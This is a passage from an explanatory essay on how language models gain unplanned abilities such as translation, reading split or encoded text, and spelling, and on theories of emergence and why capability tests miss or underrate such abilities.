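Larger models may therefore depend less on translations in their training data. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model was probably undertrained because it saw no more text than the smaller one. Nobody retrained the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM without the translations. The experiment also could not settle the argument about Bengali. On the group of less common languages that includes Bengali, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.6 BLEU with all the data and 2.0 without the translations, so it had little ability to lose.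 PaLM saw Bengali translations, but nobody knows whether it needed them.

### Which examples a model needs

Later experiments narrowed down which bilingual text matters. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with 1.35 billion parameters each on English web text combined with French, German or Spanish. Removing documents in two languages, which made up about 2% of the text, lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU.

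The researchers then put back one kind of bilingual document at a time. Direct translations, from sources such as online dictionaries, Airbnb listings and theses with abstracts in two languages, made up about 0.3% of all the text. Adding them back brought the score back to 20.2. Documents that mixed languages without translating were five times as common, but adding them back raised the score only to 12.4.

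The models trained without bilingual documents often failed to use the right language. When asked to translate from English into German, one wrote German only 43.6% of the time and mostly copied the English otherwise. Its German translations were also worse, scoring 7.7 against 17.4 for the model trained on all the data. They tended to keep the gist but lose details. For example, one described a man who was a hero to his kids and his wife as a hero to his family and his wife.

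Shao and colleagues found that performance on other tasks, such as commonsense reasoning in several languages, barely dropped. Some of these results mean little because the models were so weak. On a German version of the ARC science questions, the model trained on all the data scored 22.9%, no better than guessing among four options, so its score had no real room to fall.

Their measurements inside the models are better evidence. They took a sentence's vector at a middle layer and looked for the closest sentence vector in the other language. The closest vector belonged to the correct translation 93.7% of the time in models trained on all the data, and 92.5% of the time in models trained without bilingual documents. For single words, removing those documents lowered the figure from 68.7% to 55.1%. The models could learn to match sentences across languages without seeing both languages in one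 document, but they needed translations in order to match words precisely.

The placement of examples in the data also matters. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added English, Chinese and Indonesian sentences to the training data of a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They placed each Chinese or Indonesian sentence next to its English translation in one version and next to a random English sentence in another. Although both versions contained the same sentences, the model scored 22.0 BLEU translating from English into Indonesian with the first and 2.0 with the second. A search that only counted how much Indonesian the data contained could not have predicted this difference.

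When Qorib and colleagues put all the translations at the beginning of training, the model learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once they ran out. In another test, they ended training with translations from English into Indonesian only. The model scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.1 in the other. So a model trained on plenty of examples of a skill can still end up without it, or able to perform it only in the direction the examples show.

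### Searching open training data

Qorib and colleagues also studied how individual words were translated by a model trained on an open, mostly English corpus without added translations. For each Chinese or Indonesian word in a test, they searched the corpus to count how often the word occurred and check whether its English translation ever appeared within the same 2,048 tokens. Among words of similar frequency, the model was more likely to translate those that had appeared near their translations. But the model could hardly translate, scoring below 3 BLEU in every direction, so the result concerns isolated successes.

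*OLMoTrace* (2025) is a more general tool that finds exact matches between an OLMo model's output and its complete training data, including the post-training data. It searches trillions of tokens in real time. This is a good way to check for recitation. If a model appears to decode a Base64 string, a user could search for the decoded sentence, and a long exact match would suggest that the model had remembered it. Finding no match would be less informative, because the model could have learned Base64 from thousands of other strings.

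Outsiders cannot search the training data of most models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about 41 models from 17 families, notes that public weights do not guarantee public training data. The report on Meta's first Llama model named the sources of its data and their proportions, but later reports were less specific about where the text came from. To trace many of the abilities that surprised users, outsiders therefore depend on disclosures such as OpenAI's remark about chess games.

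### Looking for whole words inside the model

Researchers need only a model's weights to study its internals. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a vector of numbers at every token's position. Researchers can read these vectors, change them and see how the changes affect the answer.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) broke down the activity of a tiny one-layer model into thousands of recurring patterns, called features. Some features responded to Base64, and one responded mainly to Base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction that helps predict the next characters. But these features are evidence only that the model recognises the encoding.

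*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went further by interfering with the vectors. Zheng and colleagues had shown that models can read ordinary English split into single characters surprisingly well. The new study investigated whether models do this by working with the letters directly or by first rebuilding the words. It used three post-trained models and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

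The first step was to look for the rebuilt words. Every token in the vocabulary has an input vector, which the model uses when that token appears in the text. At each layer, Yang and colleagues compared the vector at each letter's position with all of these input vectors and kept the five best matches. They then checked how many of the tokens in the standard tokenization appeared anywhere among the matches:

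recovery score = |T ∩ P| / |T|

T is the set of distinct tokens in the standard tokenization, and P is the set of matches at that layer. If "What is natural gas?" has five standard tokens and four of them are in P, the score is 80%. The table gives each model's highest score at any layer on a set of easy science questions, along with its accuracy on them. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, standard tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Recovery score |
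|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |

All three models rebuilt many of the words, even though the input contained only letters. A word could in principle count as recovered by matching at an unrelated position. When Yang and colleagues counted only matches at the word's own letters, the scores fell slightly and the pattern stayed the same.

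However, the recovery score does not predict accuracy well. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, larger versions recovered more words early on and lost less accuracy. Splitting the text lowered accuracy by 24.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 6.7 points for the 3-billion version and 2.3 points for the 7-billion version. The study has no good explanation for the differences between families.

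### Removing the rebuilt words

The model might rebuild a word and then make no use of it. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the rebuilt words and measured accuracy again. Each token also has an output vector, which the model uses when it calculates how likely that token is to come next. They treated this vector as the direction that stands for the word, and at each of the word's letters they subtracted the part of the model's vector that pointed that way:

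h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here h is the vector at one letter, w is the word's direction, and ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h points along w. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). Then ⟨h, w⟩ is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Everything in the word's direction is gone and the rest is untouched. (This works exactly only if w has length 1, as it does here.)

The researchers started the removal at a chosen layer and continued it to the last. Accuracy fell substantially in all three models when they started in the early layers, where the first words appeared, but hardly changed when they started late. In Llama, removing the small share of words that it recovered early greatly reduced accuracy. This suggests that the models need the rebuilt words to understand the question and no longer need them by the later layers.

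The evidence for a causal role is good but not perfect. Starting the removal at an earlier layer also means interfering at more layers, which could do more harm regardless of what is removed. Yang and colleagues do not report removing the direction of an unrelated word in the same way, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from the interference itself.

Their next experiment partly makes up for this. Through attention, each position in the text takes in information from itself and earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. Yang and colleagues set the weights between letters of the same word to zero, so that the "r" in "France", for example, could no longer take in information directly from the "F". This reduced accuracy considerably when done from the early layers onwards, but much less when done only from later layers. Blocking just the first five layers lowered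 the recovery scores of all three models.

The damage can be very specific. For example, when the question "What is the capital of France?" was split into single characters, a model normally gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, followed by Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. The model still had the information that the question was about a capital, but had largely lost the information about which country.

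Split text may be new to a model, but the model probably reads it using a process it learned in ordinary training, where it often has to join the pieces of rare words. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on how models do this with standard tokens. Their own experiments show how the ability works but not whether a developer intended it, because a model deliberately trained on split text might rebuild words in the same way.

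### How models learn the letters in a token

Spelling involves both rebuilding a word from its letters and finding the letters in a word that the model receives as a single token. A model needs the second skill to count the r's in "strawberry", a famous question that many models have gotten wrong. Ordinary text contains few explicit examples of spelling, because people can see how a word is spelled and rarely write it out letter by letter.

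Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, describe this as low mutual information between the text around a word, X, and the word's letters, C:

I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

The value is zero if the surrounding text gives no clue to the letters, but it is not quite the right measure. Surrounding text helps to predict words, which is why language models work, and it helps just as much to predict their spellings, because a spelling identifies a word. The model lacks a link between the token's number and the letters it stands for.

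The experiments isolate that link well. Cosma and colleagues invented vocabularies of random "words", each 4, 6 or 8 characters long, and trained small models on 19 tasks with them. Seven tasks involved moving, replacing or removing whole words, for example by reversing their order. The other 12 involved letters, such as deleting every "r" or writing each word backwards. An intact word was always one token, but a word with a letter missing appeared as single characters. The models could therefore learn each token's spelling only by comparing the inputs with the correct outputs.

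The models learned the word tasks fairly quickly. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words. Cosma and colleagues also built a version with an extra module that gave the model the letters of each token directly. The table shows how many training steps each version needed to pass 0.5% accuracy on the letter tasks with four-character words. That threshold is very low, so it marks only the start of learning.

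| Parameters | 8,192 words | 8,192 words, letters supplied | 16,384 words | 16,384 words, letters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Doubling the vocabulary delayed the start of learning by about 40% in the two larger models without the module. The smallest model with the module started to learn at about the same time as a model 15 times its size without it. The tasks were the same, so the delay came mostly from the missing link between tokens and letters.

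The researchers repeated the test with sentences from Wikipedia and the real tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. Without the module, their small model never learned how the words were spelled, even though it was training on letter tasks. Much larger models do learn a good deal of spelling from general training, and Yang and colleagues cite studies that found traces of it in the vectors of individual tokens. This knowledge could plausibly come from typing errors, word lists and rare words that the tokenizer splits up, but experiments on small models trained on letter tasks cannot show which of these sources matter. The strawberry question has also embarrassed developers for years, and some have probably added letter counting to post-training, so a correct answer from a recent model is weak evidence that the skill is unplanned.

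## Theories of why these abilities appear and how suddenly

Searching training data and model internals can explain an ability once someone has found it. A good theory would also predict which abilities a model will acquire, and at what size. Researchers have proposed four main explanations that are largely compatible, but none accounts for all the results of experiments with scrambled and encoded text.

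### Skills as a means to prediction

The simplest explanation, from Nolfi, is that training rewards any skill that helps predict text, even if no developer asked for it. He compares this to evolution, which produced walking and flying only because they helped organisms reproduce. He argues that the process works well in language models because the prediction error is so informative that any improvement in a relevant skill lowers it.

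Nolfi expects that the less directly a skill helps with prediction, the less likely it is to develop. He also expects that models trained only on human text will not develop "alien abilities", or abilities unknown to humans, because human abilities are enough to understand what humans write. He contrasts these models with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that were new to people.

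Nolfi's account explains well why models can decode Base64 and text shifted by 13 letters. Both are common on the web, so decoding them helps a model predict what comes next. The account explains less well why some models can read text split into single characters almost as well as normal text. The tokenizer never produces such text, so reading it cannot have lowered the error in training. The account can still explain this ability if models read split text with a process they learned for rare words, as the experiments on rebuilt words suggest. But almost any ability could be a by-product of something useful, which makes the account hard to disprove.

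The prediction about alien abilities is also hard to test. GPT-4 can restore sentences in which every letter has moved, which few people could do at a glance, but anyone who solves anagrams has a slower form of the same ability. The argument applies only to training on human text, but reasoning models learn partly by trial and error with automatic rewards, which is closer to how AlphaZero learned.

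### Common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to predict the order in which models learn skills. They assume that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, which a model has either learned or not. Some pieces are useful far more often than others. The piece ranked k in usefulness helps with a share of predictions

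p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness falls. A well-trained model learns the most useful pieces first. Once it has learned n of them, its remaining avoidable error comes from the rarer ones. Adding these up gives

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_n is the model's average error and L_∞ is the error that would remain if it had learned everything. For Pythia, a family of open models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083. With that value, doubling the number of skills reduces the avoidable error by only about 6%. A developer who watched only the average error would see a small, smooth improvement while the model learned as many skills as it had before.

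In one experiment, neural networks were trained on 500 artificial puzzles, some far more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally starting with the most common, but their average error across all the puzzles fell smoothly.

The theory also assumes that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so a skill that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as much text to learn. Repeating the same text does not help, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the theory to study training when data is scarce.

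This fits the shift cipher experiments well, since GPT-4 did far better with the three shifts most common on the web than with the others. However, even with a shift of 13, it decoded ordinary sentences much more often than shuffled, unlikely ones, whereas a skill that is either learned or not should work about equally well on both.

Michaud and colleagues could reply that decoding a sentence uses several skills. They found that Pythia's predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, as they would if each depended on more than one skill. But applying the theory to ciphers requires deciding what counts as one skill. If every shift is a separate skill, a model needs plenty of examples of each, but if one general rule covers all shifts, examples of one also help with the others. Claude 3's success with some rare shifts suggests that models can learn something like the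 general rule, but no one could have predicted this from the theory.

A fixed order of learning also implies that a stronger model should have all the skills of a weaker one. But in the experiment with obscure symbols, an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood some encodings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, though this may be partly due to chance or differences in training data.

Michaud and colleagues think the riskiest assumption in their quantization model is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, although some clearly build on others. Nolfi cites evidence that models learn to identify checkmate only after they can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites similar findings for other tasks. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately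 predicts how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps.

### New combinations of known skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) explains how a model could handle combinations of skills it never saw in training. The theory assumes that each passage of text requires several skills, mixed at random. For example, a sentence might say that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. A model that gets this wrong will also predict the rest of the passage badly, so a lower prediction error should mean fewer misunderstandings.

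Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages and a larger model misunderstands 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, the larger model misunderstands something in at most 10% of the pairs, twice its rate for single passages. Because skills are mixed at random, Arora and Goyal can treat a pair of passages as a test of pairs of skills. The larger model is therefore at least as reliable on most pairs of skills as the smaller model is on single skills.

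Past measurements suggest that a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable error, so it should double the number of skills a model can combine. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills individually. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, after three tenfold increases, should be good at most combinations of eight. There are about 10³² ways to choose eight skills in order, so the training text could have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

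Solving a maths problem written with every word reversed takes two skills, restoring the text and doing the maths. GPT-4o was good at each skill separately but much worse at using both at once. This result is consistent with Arora and Goyal's theory, which guarantees competence only on text like the training data, because people rarely write maths problems this way. But that limit means the theory predicts little about the strangest inputs that models can read.

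Decoding the Bacon cipher takes only two simple skills, dividing a string into groups and looking up each group in a table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still decoded none of the texts, perhaps partly because of the limit on its replies.

### Percolation

The fourth explanation comes from the mathematics of networks. Random links between many dots at first form only small clusters. Once there are enough links, the clusters quickly merge into one that contains a large share of the dots. This sudden change is called percolation.

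Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply this to facts about things and their properties. Suppose a model has read that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk. It can connect "lawyer" to "man" through walking and infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. With few facts, most such inferences are impossible. With |E| things and |K| properties, the large cluster forms at about

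√(|E| × |K|)

links. For 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links.

Lubana and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial language with 10 classes of things. The model learned the grammar first, then which descriptions suited which things. The results matched the theory's prediction that the amount of training needed before rapid progress on descriptions begins is proportional to the square root of the number of properties. Four times as many properties should therefore take twice as much training.

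The model also had to put shuffled words back in order, which is the closest any of the four theories has come to a direct test on scrambled text. The prediction failed on this task. The training needed grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as much training. The power rose to nearly 2 when the researchers doubled the number of things. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they suspect that unscrambling depends on other mechanisms the model must also learn.

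Cosma and colleagues used the same theory to explain why models learn the letters inside tokens so late. It predicts that doubling the vocabulary delays the start of learning by a factor of √2, or about 41%, which is close to what they measured. However, the reasoning behind the formula does not apply well to spelling. In the artificial language, two things in the same class can generally share properties, but two words that both contain an "r" need not share any other letter. The reasoning also fits ciphers poorly, because each coded letter stands for only one plain letter, so a model that inferred extra links would make mistakes.

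### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Its examples include recovering a word from its scrambled letters and doing three-digit arithmetic. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on the arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters.

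Failures at one model size had also misled researchers about their cause. When given one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed a change. PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later beat chance without that change.

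In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two measures. One required the model's answer to match the expected answer exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely.

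If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a perfect answer is

P(all correct) = p^L

The table shows how a steady improvement per token turns into a jump for longer answers.

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

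A small test makes an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time has about a 31% chance of failing all 100 questions on a test with 20-token answers, and a tester would then record that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and found smooth improvement when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they used more questions, even the small models did better than chance at getting whole answers right.

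### Limits of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. Suppose a model applies the right shift to nine coded messages out of ten and the wrong shift to the tenth. It gets about 90% of the letters right and 90% of the messages right, whereas the formula gives 12% for messages of 20 tokens. The formula also explains less of the jump in unscrambling words, because the answer is a single word, only a few tokens long.

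A measure that changes smoothly may also be a poor measure of the skill. Lubana and colleagues point out that if the correct sum is 21, counting wrong digits gives 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10.

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that models gave to the correct option began to rise only after their pre-training error had fallen below a certain level. Tests of restoring scrambled news also gave partial credit, but GPT-3.5-turbo still scored about four times as high as text-davinci-003 on the most heavily scrambled text. These two models differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

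The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is still largely right about long answers, and it offers some hope of predicting an ability before it appears. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks, as small models grew, they gave the correct answers higher probabilities even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not show how large a model had to be for its scores to rise.

In practice, an answer is often useful only if all of it is correct. A passport number with one wrong digit is useless, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. When a task requires 20 correct tokens, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% per token turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. Smooth measures can help with forecasting, but only for tasks that someone has thought to test and has correct answers for. For example, researchers won't track a model's per-token accuracy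 on an encoding they don't suspect it can read.

### Variation between training runs

Researchers still disagree about whether these abilities appear suddenly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Recent experiments suggest a third possibility, that the jumps are real but partly due to luck. Developers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Each training run starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so another model of the same size could turn out differently.

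In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and one that did badly, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

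Training only one model of each size can make a skill seem to require a certain size when larger models are just more likely to learn it. For example, if models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and a developer trains one of each, there is a 74% chance that the models fail up to some size and succeed at every larger size.

Zhao and colleagues also found a true minimum size. Models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

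To test larger models without training them from scratch, the researchers replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5 models with random weights and trained them further, partly on MMLU questions. With one mix of data, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which scored near zero because it had not learned to give answers in the required form. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. The experiment therefore mostly shows how models learn an answer format, and it may not represent full training runs.

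*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All runs of the two largest sizes learned it, but some runs of the smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned it abruptly and at different points in training, with larger models learning earlier on average.

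The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention. To test whether these changes caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took a model saved just before a jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the obstacle had been learning which parts of the input to attend to. However, the models were small, and each task was a single prompt.

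Neither study tested scrambled or encoded text. If luck also affects which rare codes a model learns to read, that would help explain why closely related Claude models understood different encodings. Failing to find an ability in one model would then not rule it out in another of the same size, even if both had trained on the same data.

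## Why tests in standard formats miss abilities

If luck in training partly decides which rare skills a model learns, testers have to check each model separately. Their tests can miss an ability completely, underrate it, or overrate it.

Developers base safety decisions on such tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind typically uses tests for dangerous abilities to argue that a model lacks the skills for serious misuse and therefore needs no safeguards. This argument is wrong if the tests miss a dangerous ability, and may be wrong if they underrate one, depending on how close the score was to the level at which the developer would add safeguards.

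Few cases of a test missing an ability are documented, because someone has to discover the ability later in another way. For example, ChatGPT played decent chess once a user sent it the full list of moves at every turn. Most experiments start from a skill that testers already know about, so they measure how much a test underrates it.

### Skills that no question requires

A test measures only the skills its questions require, and it reveals very little about those that only a few questions require. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assembled 195 tasks to compare ways of running GPT-4 as an agent. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight, and cybersecurity made up 2%. A model that went from failing both cybersecurity tasks to solving both would have gained two points, well within the margin of error. METR did not intend the collection as a test of dangerous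 abilities, but anyone who used the average to measure general ability would have learned almost nothing about the model's hacking ability.

The choice of tasks also depended on what models could already do. For some groups of tasks, METR first ran a trial agent and kept the group only if the agent succeeded at least once. This is a sensible way to find tasks of the right difficulty, but it removes the tasks that would reveal a new skill in a later model.

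A model with a high average score can do badly on neighbouring tasks, though testers often assume it will do well. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, did badly on maths problems with reversed words. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection, even as their averages rise.

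### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose a tester tries a task 100 times in one format and the model fails every time. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is

P(no success) = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For a success rate of 3%, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hundred failures are therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 3%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

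A success rate below 3% can still matter. If it is 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That is enough when success is easy to recognise, as with a program meant to break into a server. The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that always picks its most probable token will usually give the same answer 100 times, which amounts to one attempt.

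Most importantly, the 3% applies only to the format the tester used. Suppose there are 20 plausible formats, the skill shows in only one of them, and the tester picks five at random. The test will miss the skill 75% of the time, because 15 of the 20 formats are left out. If the skill shows in two of the 20 formats, the chance of missing it is (15/20) × (14/19), or 55%. More attempts in the same five formats cannot reduce either figure.

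A tester who can make only 100 attempts should therefore consider how to divide them among formats. The table assumes that the model shows the skill in only one of 20 formats and succeeds half the time in that format.

| How the tester uses 100 attempts | Chance of missing the skill |
|---|---|
| 100 in one format | 95% |
| 20 in each of five formats | 75% |
| 5 in each of 20 formats | 3% |

A standard benchmark is like the first row, since it contains many questions in one format. Spreading the attempts across formats helps much less if the skill is unreliable. If a model succeeds one time in twenty in the right format, five attempts in that format will all fail 77% of the time.

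A tester could also have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to read some of the obscure encodings that Erziev tested. The model understood 301 of up to 4,342, or about 7%, so a tester who picked five of the 4,342 at random would have had about a 70% chance of finding none that it could read.

### Small changes to the prompt

Tiny changes to a prompt can affect the score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout, such as the capitalization of a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it, or whether the options had letters or numbers. They tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions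 did not eliminate this sensitivity to layout.

The layout also affected which model scored higher, so a fixed prompt can favour one model over another. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) replied that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues had mostly checked which of the permitted answers the model rated most probable, without having it write an answer. Hua and colleagues compared this method, and rigid matching rules for written answers, with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each.

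On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts under the older method. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. The table shows how closely the models' rankings agreed across prompts, where 1 means the order was always the same and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Older scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
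| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the older scoring already recognised different ways of writing the same expression. This supports the argument that the problem is crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ranking of the four models still varied considerably between prompts. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions, they reached the same verdict for all 12 prompts on only 52% of the questions. A model that often guesses could easily produce this pattern, because changing the prompt can change its guesses while its average score stays the same.

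The reply is convincing for ordinary questions. Crude scoring still underrates the model, but the remedy is to fix the scoring before searching for better prompts. However, the 12 prompts were all paraphrases in clean English, and neither study is much help with skills that appear only when the input looks completely different, as when it is a chess game in its usual notation.

### Answers that the grader marks wrong

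Grading rules can change a model's score substantially even when its answers stay the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies three rules to one set of answers to maths problems. A rule based on a special final-answer marker counted 1,159 answers as correct, and a rule that used the last number in each answer counted 1,192. A looser rule often picked up numbers from the working and counted only 720, about 40% fewer than the last-number rule.

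*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes the same problem in a contest with puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The grader compared answers line by line, so one missing line could cause all the correct answers after it to be marked wrong. Simple repairs, such as removing labels the model had added, never lowered a score, and they raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

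Better grading cannot fix every loss caused by a test's format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested four models and found that having to reason and fill in a structured form at the same time lowered accuracy when a task was already near the limit of what the model could do. Neither prompt length nor errors in reading the form explained the loss. Tests of new abilities are especially vulnerable, because a skill that has only just appeared is by definition near the model's limit.

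A model's replies can hide a skill as well, as with the base models that Zheng and colleagues tested on split text.

### Steps, tools and scaffolds

In 2022, researchers found that models solved more reasoning problems when prompted to write intermediate steps or shown examples of them. This became known as step-by-step or chain-of-thought prompting. It did not change the models' weights, so earlier tests that required an immediate answer had underestimated what the models could do. Reasoning models now write these steps by default, but testers can still turn them off or allow too little output for them.

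Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* lists prompting as one of five ways to improve a finished model. The others are tools, better data for fine-tuning, choosing among several candidate answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that organise the model's work. Epoch AI measures each improvement by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, so the gain from a better prompt can be compared with the gain from a larger model.

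Step-by-step reasoning can also lower a model's score. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, 33 teams tried it, and on average it lowered their scores. The extra text made answers harder to extract and used up limited time, so the lower scores may have had little to do with the models' ability to solve the puzzles.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded score and the score the same model gets with better elicitation. METR used its 195 tasks to measure how much of GPT-4's performance came from post-training and how much from the scaffold. In a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the post-trained model on 30%. Better prompts, better tools, and a program that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step raised the post-trained model's success rate to 38%, but that gain could be due to chance.

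The 5% figure is probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a tester who uses an off-the-shelf scaffold can create an elicitation gap by accident.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a similar comparison with newer models. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve reading files and browsing the web. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop; a loop with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing; and one in which the model made a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points.

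That figure excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault. If those count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two, which could explain part of the gap. Opus depended on the scaffold more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

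More elaborate scaffolds are not always better. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two commercial coding scaffolds did no better than METR's general ones. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead of a simple loop in 50.7% of samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% for GPT-5. During these checks, METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks.

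### Token budgets

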